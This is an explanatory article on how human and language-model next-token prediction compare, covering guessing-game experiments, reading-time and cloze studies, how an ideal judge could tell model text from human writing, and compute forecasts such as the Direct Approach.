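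The researchers recalculated the models' results using the same 11 answers, and then with coarser rounding. Coarser rounding raised the models' perplexity significantly but hardly changed the people's. This suggests that the people gained little from the finer choices. It does not show how well they would have done with more practice at giving probabilities.

The method also assumes that everyone has the same probabilities for the next token, which is clearly false. The sample of text was small, since 80 of the 120 items came from eight web pages. But the players still did worse than the models when the researchers left out random halves of the players, or kept only the 84 items where the right answer was a word. The experiment is reasonable evidence that human perplexity is high, but it can't give a precise value.

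### What peer review changed

The researchers added the tests of word tokens, training overlap and coarser rounding during peer review. Fabien Roger, a co-author, later wrote in a comment on the original post that the first results had been "slightly overstated". He thought people's trouble with tokens was a big reason for their low scores, and that their trouble with fine-grained probabilities might help explain their high perplexity.

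The published paper and Roger's comment conflict on GPT-2-small. The paper's discussion says people are worse at next-token prediction than models of that size, though some might beat GPT-2-small with enough practice. Roger wrote, "I no longer think GPT-2-small is not clearly worse than humans". Read literally, this means GPT-2-small may well be clearly worse than people. He probably meant that he no longer considered it clearly better, since he was describing how the first claims had gone too far. Either reading is weaker than the paper's claim.

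The paper's abstract is more cautious than its discussion and mentions only larger models, GPT-Neo-1.3B and GPT-2-large. Roger remained confident that people do much worse than the smallest base models in practical use, such as StableLM-1.6B. There is therefore good evidence that models with about a billion parameters or more predict better than people, but the evidence for GPT-2-small is uncertain.

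### Other comparisons

For *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, a study of how the brain processes speech, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) had people predict each word of a 30-minute podcast story. They divided the transcript among six groups of 50 people. Each group first listened to the story up to its part, then saw at most the ten latest words on screen. The average person got 28% of the words right. A 48-layer version of GPT-2, which could use up to 1,024 tokens of context, got 36%. Always guessing "the" would have scored 6%.

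The 28% is the average score of individuals, although Shlegeris and colleagues describe it as the accuracy of an ensemble of 50 people. The group's most popular guess did much better, and about as well as GPT-2. It was right on 36.8% of the words, and GPT-2 was right on 36.0%. Both were right on 27.6% of the words, only the group on 9.2%, and only GPT-2 on 8.4%.

Before these studies, people were commonly said to have a perplexity of about 12 per word, compared with 20.5 for GPT-3. Shlegeris and colleagues trace the comparison to a 2020 presentation by Steve Omohundro, who took the human figure from a 2017 paper by Shen and colleagues. The main problem with the comparison is that the people in the 2017 study did not predict any words. A minor problem is that the two numbers come from different collections of text.

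Shen and colleagues had people rate sentences from 0 (clearly inhuman) to 3 (clearly human), then divided the number of 3s by the number of 0s to get a score. They fitted a cubic curve relating this score to perplexity for several language models, the best of which was a small neural network of an older type, and extended the curve far beyond those models to estimate a "human" perplexity. A cubic curve can go almost anywhere outside the range of its data, so the result is unreliable. Even a reliable result would only estimate how low a model's perplexity must be before its sentences look human, and people could be much worse than that at predicting text themselves.

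OpenAI also published a human perplexity of about 1 to 2 for LAMBADA, a test of guessing single words that require broad context, compared with 3 for GPT-3. It gave no source for the human figure, which Shlegeris and colleagues suspect was an educated guess. Performance on these specially chosen words is weak evidence of performance on ordinary web text.

### Predicting text and writing it

The small models that beat people at next-token prediction lacked many human skills. People wrote more coherent text than GPT-2. In 2022, researchers generally considered language models worse than people at answering questions and writing code, and some people did better than any model on MATH, a collection of mathematics problems. Later models improved greatly at all of these tasks.

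The original post called language models "wildly superhuman at language modeling". Matthew Barnett objected in the comments that this was misleading, because developers build the models to write text. He compared it to training a robot to play tennis by having it imitate expert players. He argued that most people would say the robot had reached human level only when it played as well as a person, even if it could already predict an expert's next muscle movement better than a person could. For language models, he preferred to test whether people could tell long generated texts from real ones.

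The researchers replied that writing and predicting are very different tasks. Writing takes only one reasonable continuation, while predicting requires estimating how likely every plausible continuation is. One player guessed "deserved" where the text had "earned", and "drive" where it had "dedication". Both were sensible guesses but counted as errors. A model can lower its loss by learning how often authors choose each word, but this does little to make its writing more coherent. A model trained only to write coherently could ignore many such details, so it could write better than a predictor of the same size while predicting worse.

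Barnett answered that a language model assigns probabilities to whole texts, so it is natural to test it on whole texts. But a text's surprise is the sum of the surprise of each of its tokens, so a model that predicts tokens better on average will also give real texts a higher probability.

He then argued that an article by a human expert would be more typical of human writing than an article by a model. Occasional incoherence does little harm to a model's predictions, but it can produce an article that no person would write. Another commenter replied that he was comparing what people and models write, not how well they predict, and that if the goal is to write what people write, no model could do better than people.

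Much of the dispute is about what "language modeling" should mean. The experiments support the claim that models have lower loss than people, but Barnett is right that this alone doesn't make models better writers.

Some of the researchers cared about loss because they were trying to understand how language models work internally. A model that predicts better than people probably relies on knowledge about text that people lack, which could make it harder to understand.

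### The players' lack of practice

Another objection is that the people were beginners. A program is superhuman at Go if it beats the best players in the world, who have trained for years. The most practiced players of the guessing game had spent about five hours on it. They did no better than average, but this is weak evidence about what people could do after years of practice. Shlegeris and colleagues thought it very unlikely that even the best people could beat models substantially larger than GPT-Neo-1.3B, but nobody tested this.

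One commenter on the post argued that the game does not measure the brain's real ability to predict words, because the brain may predict very well during reading without making those predictions available to conscious thought. The commenter compared asking people to name tokens to connecting GPT-3 to a robot body and judging its language ability by how well the robot used a mouse. The commenter thought people's internal predictions were probably at least as good as the models', because people were better at reading, writing and mathematics.

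Others replied that people might do these things without predicting text extremely well. The brain might also predict what a speaker means and ignore small differences in wording that don't matter in practice. Loss depends heavily on such differences, so perhaps no part of the brain would beat GPT-3 on this measure.

### Evidence from reading

Reading experiments can partly test what people expect without asking them to guess. People generally read predictable words faster than surprising ones, so researchers can check whether readers spend longer on words to which a model assigns lower probability.

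*To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) reviews experiments that compare models' predictions with people's reading times. At first, models that predicted text better also matched reading times better. From about 2022, researchers testing more powerful models found the opposite, because those models assigned words higher probabilities than readers seemed to. This is evidence against the idea that people silently predict as well as large models do, but it isn't conclusive, because the brain might make predictions that don't affect reading speed.

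Oh and Linzen attribute the difference largely to memory. Llama 3 trained on up to 15 trillion words, while a typical English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million by age 12. A large model is therefore likely to predict "Tupelo" after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", but many readers don't know where he was born. A study of reading times found that models predicted proper names much better than readers did, and that the gap grew with model size.

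Models also have near-perfect access to the earlier text. When a passage repeats, a model can give each repeated word a probability close to one. People predict the repeated words less accurately, and their reading does not speed up as much as perfect memory would allow. Limiting a model's access to earlier words often makes its predictions match human reading times better. Oh and Linzen call the evidence for their explanation preliminary, because most of it comes from natural texts that did not vary memory in a controlled way.

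A larger experiment in 2026, partly funded by the US National Science Foundation (NSF), tested garden-path sentences, which initially mislead the reader. The NSF's summary, *What human reading reveals about AI prediction capabilities*, gives the example "The hiker found the dog was a delightful companion." Most readers first assume that the hiker discovered the dog, and have to reinterpret the sentence at "was". Adding "that" after "found" removes the ambiguity.

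Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, recorded the eye movements of 368 people. They calculated each word's surprise with 409 versions of language models, all fairly small or old by 2026 standards. They used ordinary sentences to estimate how surprise affects reading, then predicted what readers would do at the difficult words. The table gives the average increase caused by the ambiguity across three types of garden-path sentence:

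| Measure | People | Largest model prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the key word before reading on | 17 ms | 12 ms |
| Looking back from the key word | 92% more often | 8% more often |
| Looking back from the next word | 102% more often | 21% more often |
| Time before passing the next word, after looking back | 584 ms | 29 ms |

The models accurately predicted the small delay when people kept reading, but greatly underestimated how often people looked back and how long they spent rereading. Raising the models' surprisal estimates alone would not fix this. Timkey and colleagues found that, for words to which GPT-2 assigned a surprisal of 12 to 15 bits, readers who looked back took an average of 1,840 milliseconds to move on in garden-path sentences, compared with 802 milliseconds in ordinary ones.

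Models with more parameters and training data predicted even smaller effects. Adding memory limits to the models did not solve the problem either, although Oh and Linzen had suggested that models handle these sentences easily because they can track several interpretations at once. Timkey and colleagues conclude that people probably reread to correct a mistaken interpretation. If so, people and models differ in how they process sentences, but not necessarily in which words they expect.

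This conclusion is still in dispute. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) argues that surprise from a neural language model can account for these effects. It acknowledges that earlier models predicted only about a tenth to a thirtieth of the slowdown in experiments where readers press a button to reveal each word. If the argument is right, the failure may be due to the particular models researchers have tested.

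### Models' probabilities and people's guesses

Another way to compare people's expectations with a model's is to ask many people to complete the same sentence. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) compares human responses to 3,085 unfinished sentences, each with at least 100 responses, with the probabilities from Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. For "He hated bees and feared encountering a", people's most common answer was "hive", while the largest model's was "swarm".

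When three out of four people gave the same word, the best-matching model gave it a probability of only about 25% on average. Jacobs and Grobol suggest that the model is miscalibrated. But calibration is judged against the words writers use, and people's answers are not a sample of those. People may all think of the most typical word, while writers use a greater variety. A model could therefore match real text well and still give people's favorite answers a lower probability than the share of people who chose them.

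The larger Pythia models generally matched people's answers better, although larger models tend to match reading times worse. Jacobs and Grobol think larger models are better at finding words with an appropriate meaning but less sensitive to simple patterns of which words occur together, which affect how quickly people recognize a word. It is unclear whether the trend would continue in much larger models.

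People's answers are also a crude measure of what they expect. With 100 responses, words with probabilities of one in 1,000 and one in 100,000 would both usually get none, even though their surprises are about 10 and 17 bits. *Clozing the Gap* (Nair and Oh, 2026) finds that this low resolution is one reason why models' probabilities predict reading effort better than people's own answers do. Models also distinguish better between words with similar meanings and give more accurate probabilities to rare words.

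This gives some support to the view that guessing games miss part of what people expect, but does not prove it, because a model's probabilities could match reading effort for reasons unrelated to prediction. Nair and Oh call for experiments on whether people's predictions are as fine-grained as the models'.

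## What the remaining gap means for generated text

The best models have a small excess loss per token, but it adds up over a passage, and a judge who knew the true probabilities could soon tell a person's writing from a model's. In 2023, two researchers used this relation in a method called the Direct Approach to estimate how much computing AI would need to do scientific work. A weakness of the method is that loss only measures how well a model predicts what people write, and a model's own writing can go wrong in ways that hardly affect its loss.

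### How excess loss adds up

Since the probabilities of successive tokens multiply, the logarithm of the ratio between a passage's true probability and the model's is a sum over its tokens:

ln [p(passage)/q(passage)] = Σ ln [p(xₖ)/q(xₖ)].

Here p(xₖ) and q(xₖ) are the true probability and the model's probability of token k, given the earlier text. Over human text, each term averages to the model's excess loss at that position. The KL divergence over a whole passage is the sum of these averages, so it grows in proportion to length if the excess loss is the same at every position. The same is true for bytes.

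The central estimate of the excess for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base is 0.016 nats per byte, which means the model gives each byte, on a geometric average, about 98.4% of its true probability. These small errors add up to a divergence of 48 nats over a page of 3,000 bytes, so the model typically gives the page about 10⁻²¹ of its true probability.

### How quickly an ideal judge could decide

Imagine a judge who knows both p and q, and who at first thinks a text is equally likely to come from a person or from the model. By Bayes' rule, each new byte multiplies the odds in favor of a person by p/q. If a person did write the text, the logarithm of the odds rises on average by the excess loss per byte. Reaching odds of R to 1 takes about

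n = ln R ÷ (excess loss per byte).

Odds of 20 to 1 require ln 20 ≈ 3.0 nats of evidence. The 9.7-billion-parameter Delphi model has an estimated excess of 0.129 nats per byte, so the judge needs about 3.0/0.129 = 23 bytes, or four words. At an excess of 0.016 nats per byte, the judge needs about 190 bytes, or some thirty words.

These lengths are as uncertain as the excess. Across the plausible range of entropy floors, the judge needs 16 to 27 bytes for the Delphi model. For the DeepSeek model, the minimum is about 40 bytes and there is no maximum, because its excess could be zero. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also left out the first 64 tokens of each page when they measured loss, so the figures apply to a judge who starts counting evidence after those tokens.

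The formula gives only an average. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) points out that the judge's log odds behave like a random walk with drift, so they may rise and fall many times before the judge can decide.

The formula also assumes that evidence arrives in small pieces. Sempere, in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, raises the possibility of a model that is nearly always indistinguishable from a person but has rare, clear tells. Suppose that people use a certain kind of phrase about once every 1,000 bytes and the model almost never does, but its probabilities are otherwise right. If each phrase provides 16 nats of evidence, the average is again about 0.016 nats per byte. But the judge learns almost nothing until the first phrase appears, which takes about 1,000 bytes on average instead of 190.

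### Text that the model wrote

If the model wrote the text, the judge's evidence against a human author grows at a different rate, the reverse divergence:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) ln [q(x)/p(x)].

Loss is an average over text that people write, so it does not measure the reverse divergence, which is an average over text that the model writes.

A model can have a small excess loss on human text and still generate text that is easy to tell from human writing. Suppose a model predicts perfectly except that, at every step, it puts 1% of its probability on nonsense that no person would write. It gives each real token 99% of its true probability, so its excess loss is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats per token. Given human text, an ideal judge would need about 300 tokens to reach odds of 20 to 1 that a person wrote it rather than the model. But when the model generates text, it produces nonsense about once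 every 100 tokens, and a single instance is enough to identify the model as the source. Its chance of generating 500 tokens without nonsense is less than 1%.

A model can also write convincingly despite a very high loss. Suppose recipes make up a tenth of a collection, and a model writes perfect recipes but nothing else. Its loss on the collection is infinite because it assigns zero probability to the other documents. Yet each of its recipes gives the judge only ln 10, or 2.3 nats, of evidence against a human author, however long the recipe is.

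The two divergences are nearly equal when p and q are nearly equal in every context. Liu relies on this approximation. It fails for the model that writes nonsense, even though that model's loss is within about 0.01 nats of perfect.

Researchers also measure loss by having the model predict each token from text a person wrote. When the model generates text, it continues from its own earlier tokens, including any mistakes, and its training may not have prepared it for that.

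### Why long outputs drift

If a model matched human writing exactly, the entropy of its output would equal its loss on human text. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, call a model entropy calibrated when these two quantities are equal. A model can be well calibrated on human-written contexts without being entropy calibrated, because entropy calibration depends on how the model continues from its own output.

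Braverman and colleagues found in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) that the entropy of the next word starts near the loss and then rises as the model generates more text, both in GPT-2 and in an older type of neural network. They also proved that if a model's KL divergence from the true distribution is ε, the entropy at step t differs from the loss by at most ε + √(εt). This bound grows with t, so it allows a small error at each step to cause a large one later.

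Cao and colleagues tested 19 models from four families, with roughly 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia articles, short stories and solutions to programming problems, starting from 128 tokens of human text. The researchers used 5,000 examples of each kind, each limited to 1,024 tokens. The models' loss on the human versions stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on, but the entropy of their own output kept rising.

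Larger models did little better on ordinary text. The average difference between entropy and loss scaled as model size to the power of about −0.05, so going from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters reduced it by only about a fifth. In the newer families the exponent was about −0.13, enough to cut the difference roughly in half. On code it was about −0.3, a reduction of about three quarters. In Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' fit for the Qwen2.5 family on web pages, excess loss falls with an exponent of −0.222, or by about two thirds over the same range of sizes. On ordinary text, a model's predictions therefore improve with size considerably faster than the stability of its long outputs does.

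Cao and colleagues suspect that rare tokens are to blame. In their simplified theory, a model that generates a token it saw only once in training does not know how to continue, so everything it writes afterward is more random. If token frequencies follow Zipf's law with exponent α, the chance of generating such a token falls with the number of training tokens m as

m^(1/α − 1).

Code has a measured α of 1.5, which gives an exponent of about −0.33. For ordinary text, α is close to 1 and the exponent is close to zero, because more training data keeps introducing new tokens that appear only once. The predictions are fairly close to the measured exponents, but three kinds of text are too few to establish the relationship.

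### Trading diversity for quality

Developers usually control the drift by making unlikely tokens rarer. Top-k sampling, for example, allows only the k most probable tokens at each step. Lowering the temperature shifts probability toward the more likely tokens. At a temperature of 0.8, the probabilities of two options change from 90% and 10% to 94% and 6%.

These methods make the text better but less varied. Cao and colleagues measure diversity by the loss on human text, since a model has a low loss only if it gives reasonable probabilities to nearly everything people write. When they lowered the temperature, entropy fell and loss rose. Entropy and loss matched at a similar temperature for large and small models, as one would expect if models of both sizes drift to a similar extent.

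Instruction tuning also raised loss and lowered entropy. In the largest models, it lowered entropy too far, to below the loss. *Entropy in Large Language Models* likewise estimates that text from 18 models, most of them chat models, has lower entropy than human text, though its method is crude. Chat models can thus write long, coherent answers even though they predict human text less well than the base models they were tuned from. An ideal judge could still distinguish their output from human text, perhaps by its lack of variety.

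The trade-off may not be inevitable. Cao and colleagues proved that a model could match its entropy to its loss, without raising the loss, by adjusting the probability of each candidate token according to how random the text after it would be. The proof assumes that another model can predict this future randomness accurately. The procedure is impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every position and every candidate token. Matching the entropy would not guarantee human-like text, because two sources can be equally unpredictable and produce very different text.

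### The Direct Approach

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) used the idea of a judge to forecast how much computing it would take to train transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. They assumed that "indistinguishability implies competence": if experts cannot tell a model's scientific papers from those of human scientists, the model must be at least as good at science.

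The calculation starts with the Chinchilla scaling law, which gives a model's loss for a given amount of computing. Subtracting E, the irreducible loss, leaves the excess loss per token. Dividing the evidence a judge needs by this excess gives the number of tokens the judge must read. For 90% confidence, the judge needs about 1.76 nats of evidence on average. This is less than ln 9, or 2.2 nats, because the judge stops at odds of 9 to 1 in either direction and is wrong one time in ten.

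People predict tokens poorly, so it is unsurprising that real judges miss much of the evidence. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that each token moves a human judge's log odds by a fixed fraction, 1/s, of what it would for an ideal judge, where s is the slowdown factor. A judge with s = 10 needs ten times as much text as an ideal judge. Someone who notices only a tenth of the evidence would be equally slow on average.

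The last step is to choose how long the model must go undetected and calculate how much computing power that would take. Barnett and Besiroglu give the example of a chess program that a grandmaster needs 250 moves to recognize as a program. Nearly every game ends sooner, so the program probably plays about as well as a grandmaster.

For science, Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* based the required length on a typical paper of about 5,600 tokens. The median estimate of the slowdown factor in a poll of Epoch AI's staff was 53.1. With these numbers, a model's excess loss can be at most 1.76 × 53.1/5,600 = 0.017 nats per token. Reaching that would take about 10³¹ operations, according to the original Chinchilla constants.

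The inputs were very uncertain. The poll gave a 15% chance that the slowdown factor was below about 10 and a 15% chance that it was above 290. The 80% range for the required length ran from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. The model combined these inputs with trends in spending, hardware and algorithms, and gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and a median date of 2029. Epoch AI called its guesses for the inputs highly speculative and said the results did not represent its authors' overall views.

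### Two hundred years of world output

Liu used the same method but estimated the slowdown factor from data. In an online game called *Human or Not?*, people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether the other player was a person or a machine. They were right 60% to 70% of the time, and Liu estimates that they had read 30 to 50 tokens from the other player. From these figures, Liu calculates that they gained 0.01 to 0.03 nats of evidence per token. According to the Chinchilla formula, an ideal judge of GPT-4 would have gained about 0.14 nats per token, so the slowdown factor would be between 5 and 14. This estimate is rough because the game used several different chat models and OpenAI has not published GPT-4's loss.

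With a slowdown factor of 10, GPT-4 could write about 150 words before a judge reached odds of 10 to 1 that a model wrote the text. A scientific paper of 4,000 words is about 27 times as long. In the Chinchilla formula, excess loss is proportional to compute to the power of −0.154, so a hundredfold increase in compute only doubles the length a model can write undetected. A 27-fold increase takes about two billion times as much compute. Liu assumed that GPT-4 cost $10 million to train, so the larger model would cost $2 × 10¹⁶, or about 200 years of world output. Liu concluded that the first human-level AI would almost certainly not be "a scaled-up GPT".

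This figure is very sensitive to the assumptions. Doubling the slowdown factor cuts the required computing about 90-fold. With Epoch AI's median slowdown factor of 53.1 instead of 10, the same calculation gives about $400 billion.

### How the forecasts look in 2026

By December 2026, AI models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Training these models did not require anywhere near 10³¹ operations, let alone the 4 × 10³⁴ that Liu's calculation implies. Barnett and Besiroglu put the largest training run at the time of their report at about 10²⁵ operations, a millionth of 10³¹. At the price Liu assumed for GPT-4, 10³¹ operations would cost about $5 trillion, far more than any developer has spent on training a model. The comparison is inexact because the forecasts assume the efficiency of older training methods, and newer methods achieve more with each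 operation.

Liu's main conclusion has held up. The strongest models of 2026 also rely on extensive post-training, so they are not simply larger versions of GPT-4's base model. But the figure of 200 years of world output was a poor guide to how soon AI would be able to do long, skilled work. Liu thought emulating a whole human brain would probably take less time than scaling up a GPT, yet within three years of the essay, models could often do a day's skilled programming. It is too early to judge Epoch AI's median date of 2029.

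### Is it an upper bound?

One objection to the Direct Approach is that a model can be competent without being indistinguishable from a person. A program can play Go better than any person and still be easy to recognize by its moves, and a model could likewise do excellent research in a recognizable style. Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge this, but reply that the method gives an upper bound on the computing that AI needs, because there may be ways to become competent that take less computing than imitating people almost perfectly. The abilities of the 2026 models fit the view that the estimate is an upper bound.

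However, the method gives an upper bound rather than a forecast. In a discussion of *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future*, a commenter complained that the approach used upper-bound assumptions to make an overall prediction. Barnett replied that his own estimate, after a downward adjustment, centered on about 10³² operations with 2023 algorithms, give or take a factor of 1,000. In July 2023, Epoch AI added an adjustment to its model that moved every estimate closer to 10²⁵ operations, so that 10³² became 10³⁰. The size of such an adjustment is a matter of judgment, because the method does not show how far the true requirement lies below the bound.

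The bound is also less secure than it looks, partly because it allows for human judges being slower than an ideal judge. A model with an excess loss of 0.017 nats per token could fool a judge with a slowdown factor of 53.1 for a whole paper, but an ideal judge would catch it after about 105 tokens. The evidence the human judge misses might concern only style, or it might include reasoning errors and invented data. The claim that indistinguishability implies competence is therefore much less convincing when the judge misses 98% of the evidence than when the judge is ideal.

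Sempere doubts that the slowdown factor is constant, because people who knew that they updated too slowly could correct for it, and people might also misread which way some evidence points. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed measuring the factor by having volunteers read a text word by word and stop when they were 90% sure of its source. Liu objects that nobody can calculate how an ideal judge would do, because that requires the true probability of human phrases that may never have occurred before. Liu suggests asking people to tell two language models apart instead, since the models' probabilities are known.

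Barnett and Besiroglu define their measure by how much of the model's own output a judge has to read, which depends on the reverse divergence, but the scaling law gives only the divergence on human text. If long outputs drift as much as Cao and colleagues found, a judge could recognize a base model sooner than the formula predicts.

The result depends heavily on E, which Sempere calls a "dangling parameter" because researchers can only estimate it together with the other constants. Reaching an excess loss of 0.017 nats per token takes about 10³¹ operations with the original Chinchilla constants, 10²⁹ with the 2024 refit and 10²⁸ with the 2026 refit. *Now this is forecasting* (Convergence Analysis, 2024) put the 2024 constants into a version of Epoch AI's model and likewise found earlier dates for transformative AI.

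If the fitted E is higher than the entropy of text, the calculation may not give an upper bound. If E were too high by 0.05 nats per token, a model with an apparent excess of 0.017 would have a true excess of 0.067, and a judge would recognize it in about a quarter of the expected length. If the scaling law held exactly, the true excess would never fall below 0.05, and no amount of computing would let a model pass for a person over a whole paper.

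## Which abilities the remaining loss could hold

The central estimate is that only about 5% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base's loss is excess. That small share could still include important abilities the model has yet to learn, because some abilities, such as following a long argument, may affect only a tiny share of tokens. Two essays written soon after the release of GPT-3 give conflicting accounts of what can be inferred about these abilities from a falling loss. Later experiments, and the way developers have improved models since, provide evidence on the question.

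### The argument that the last bits are deepest

Gwern (2020), in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, described what a model learns as its loss falls. The figures are rough illustrations, which he took from watching small character-level models train:

| Bits per character | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing |
| About 5 | How common each letter and the space are |
| 3 to 4 | Which words exist, and how punctuation works |
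| Below 3 | Which words tend to occur near each other |
| About 2 | How to write sentences that begin to make sense |
| 1 to 2 | How to sound human for a few sentences |

Each later step affects fewer characters. In "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things", a model that picks "he" or "she" at random makes an obvious mistake half the time. Gwern estimates that always getting the pronoun right would lower the average loss on such a sentence by less than 0.02 bits per character. Rarer mistakes, such as describing a dead character as alive ten sentences later, add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit to the loss.

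Gwern concluded that once a model has learned the easy patterns, further improvement has to come from common sense, knowledge of causes, and reasoning.

The argument is right that a missing ability raises a model's loss wherever the text depends on it. But the remaining loss also comes from obscure names, dates and authors' preferences between similar words, and a model could keep lowering its loss for a long time by learning more of these. Gwern raised this possibility himself, and said he had never found the argument convincing in the abstract. He changed his mind because GPT-3 could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text.

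He also estimated that GPT-3 had roughly halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure is in bits and the second appears to be in nats. GPT-2's loss in nats would be 2.30, so GPT-3 reduced it by only about a quarter. The new abilities therefore came with a smaller fall in loss than he thought.

### The human baseline of 0.7 bits

Gwern wrote that people achieve a loss of about 0.7 bits per character, at least 0.4 bits lower than the models of the time. He argued that if a model reached this level and predicted every text as well as a person could, it would be hard to deny that it really understood.

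The essay gives no source for the 0.7. A reader who looked for one objected that the published estimates varied enormously, and that GPT-3 might already predict better than people. Gwern replied that the figure was his own judgment, which he based on the lower end of Shannon's range (0.6 bits) and an estimate of 0.8 bits for the entropy rate of English. He leaned toward the low end because he thought experiments underestimate how well people predict, since participants get little practice and rarely see texts that require hard reasoning.

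This reply relies on 0.6 and 0.8, which are only estimates of the entropy, and people's measured losses are much higher. The best individual result in Cover and King's betting experiments was 1.26 bits. People might improve on that with more practice, but no one has reached 0.7 in an experiment.

Models have since passed the human baseline. The 9.7-billion-parameter Delphi model's loss on the August 2026 web pages is about 0.64 bits per byte, though the comparison is loose because these pages may be easier to predict than Shannon's book. Still, Delphi is a fairly small research model that reasons far worse than people do. Even smaller models were already predicting text better than people by 2022, so a loss at or below the human level is poor evidence of human abilities.

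In a footnote, Gwern assumed that GPT-3 had about twice the loss of a person and calculated that closing the gap would take 2.2 million times as much compute. He called this extrapolation irresponsible and admitted that there was little data on human prediction. If people predict text worse than GPT-3, the gap he assumed did not exist.

### The case that falling loss may reveal little

The blogger nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, accepted most of this argument. He agreed that more data and computing would keep lowering the loss, that the loss might eventually reach the entropy of text, and that a model that had learned every pattern in its training text would have a large share of human abilities. He did not think these abilities would arrive soon enough to matter.

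He imagined that most of the important abilities lie in the last tiny part of the loss above the entropy. That part could be so small that researchers would need far larger test collections to distinguish it from sampling error. Loss could then fall predictably for many years while those abilities remained out of reach. He said that the argument from loss does not rule this out, and so depends on evidence that models are already gaining abilities quickly as they grow. He did not claim to know that the abilities lie there.

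Nostalgebraist found that evidence weak. On most tests in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, GPT-3 with examples in its prompt did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that had been trained on the task. Either prompting hid much of what GPT-3 could do or the extra size had added little, and it was impossible to tell which from prompting alone. A language model learns to continue a text as its author would, including the author's mistakes, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability. He recommended training models on a task before judging them.

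He also argued that abilities should improve gradually. Raising the probability of the right token from 1% to 2% lowers the loss on that token by 0.69 nats, as much as raising it from 50% to 100%. Training therefore rewards a model for becoming passable at everything before excelling at any one skill. However, the average loss weights each skill by how often it matters, so a model may stay bad at a rare skill for a long time.

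nostalgebraist therefore predicted that larger language models would be "highly impactful, but banal". He expected them to be more reliable than GPT-2 but not fundamentally smarter, and still relatively weak at abstract reasoning. When he published the draft in November 2021, he no longer fully endorsed it. He added that early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, showed sudden improvement on some tasks at around 100 billion parameters.

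### How an average hides a rare skill

Suppose a skill matters at one token in 10,000, and a model that learns it lowers its loss by 2 nats at each of those tokens. That multiplies the probability it gives the right token by about 7.4, raising it, for example, from 13% to 96%. On a test of that skill alone, the model would go from failing most questions to passing nearly all of them, but its average loss across all tokens would fall by only 0.0002 nats per token.

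Another model could reach the same loss without the skill by saving 0.002 nats at every tenth token, perhaps by estimating slightly better how often writers choose "but" over "however".

A change of 0.0002 nats is measurable with enough text. If the difference between two models' losses on a token has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, and the tokens are independent, 25 million tokens would reduce the standard error to 0.0001 nats. For a skill that matters at one token in 10 million, the same relative precision would take 25 trillion tokens, which is as much text as a large model trains on. Nostalgebraist's sliver is therefore quite possible for very rare skills. Even when a change is measurable, the average loss does not show which skill caused it.

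DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base's estimated excess loss of 0.016 nats per byte is about 0.07 nats per token, at 4.5 bytes per token. That is enough for about 360 such skills if each lowers the loss by 0.0002 nats per token. The top of the plausible range, 0.074 nats per byte, is enough for about 1,700, and the bottom is enough for none.

A small improvement at each step of a long task can also greatly improve the chance of completing it. If a task takes 20 steps and a model gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes the whole task only 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the task 82% of the time. This improvement lowers the loss by only about 0.1 nats per step, so the loss can fall smoothly while success at the task rises steeply.

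Gwern took a similar view in an online discussion in late 2021. He suggested that the smooth loss curve is the sum of hundreds or thousands of separate jumps in ability, and said that before a model reaches human level, one can infer almost nothing from its loss about which abilities it has. A critic replied that loss and performance on most measurable tasks probably improve together, and asked him to name an exception.

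### Loss and test scores across many models

Average loss closely tracked average test scores across a wide range of models in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared 31 base models from many developers on 12 tests of knowledge, coding and mathematics. For each area, they measured loss on roughly 100 million characters of recent text, using web pages for knowledge, GitHub code for coding and research papers for mathematics. The correlation between average loss and average score was −0.93, where −1 would be a perfect straight line. A straight line predicted the average scores with a typical error of 3.1 percentage points.

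Huang and colleagues found a much weaker correlation when the text did not match the skill, as when they compared mathematics scores with loss on web pages, or knowledge scores with loss on code. This is expected from the arithmetic of rare skills, because mathematical ability matters for far more tokens in a mathematics paper than on a typical web page. They left the Qwen models out of the mathematics fit because those models had probably seen some of the test questions in training. The study covers only well-trained models, and it cannot show that lower loss caused the higher scores.

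Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) ran a more controlled comparison in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, all with the same design and mixture of English and Chinese text. On 12 tests, models with the same loss had nearly the same scores, regardless of their size or amount of training.

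But on four of the tests, MMLU (exam questions), GSM8K (mathematical word problems) and two similar tests in Chinese, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. On the two exam tests, Du and colleagues found the same threshold when they replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct answer, so all-or-nothing scoring was not the cause. Someone who had tested only models with higher losses could not have predicted from their scores when improvement would begin. This supports nostalgebraist's concern about timing, even though loss was a good guide to scores once they had started to improve.

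*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) confirms the link between loss and accuracy across several methods of stretching a limited supply of training text. Average accuracy on five fairly easy tests followed a single curve against loss, regardless of method or model size. Models of this size score close to chance on GSM8K and two other harder tests, so the study measured their loss on the correct answers instead. That loss also followed a single curve, but it does not show when a model would begin to answer correctly.

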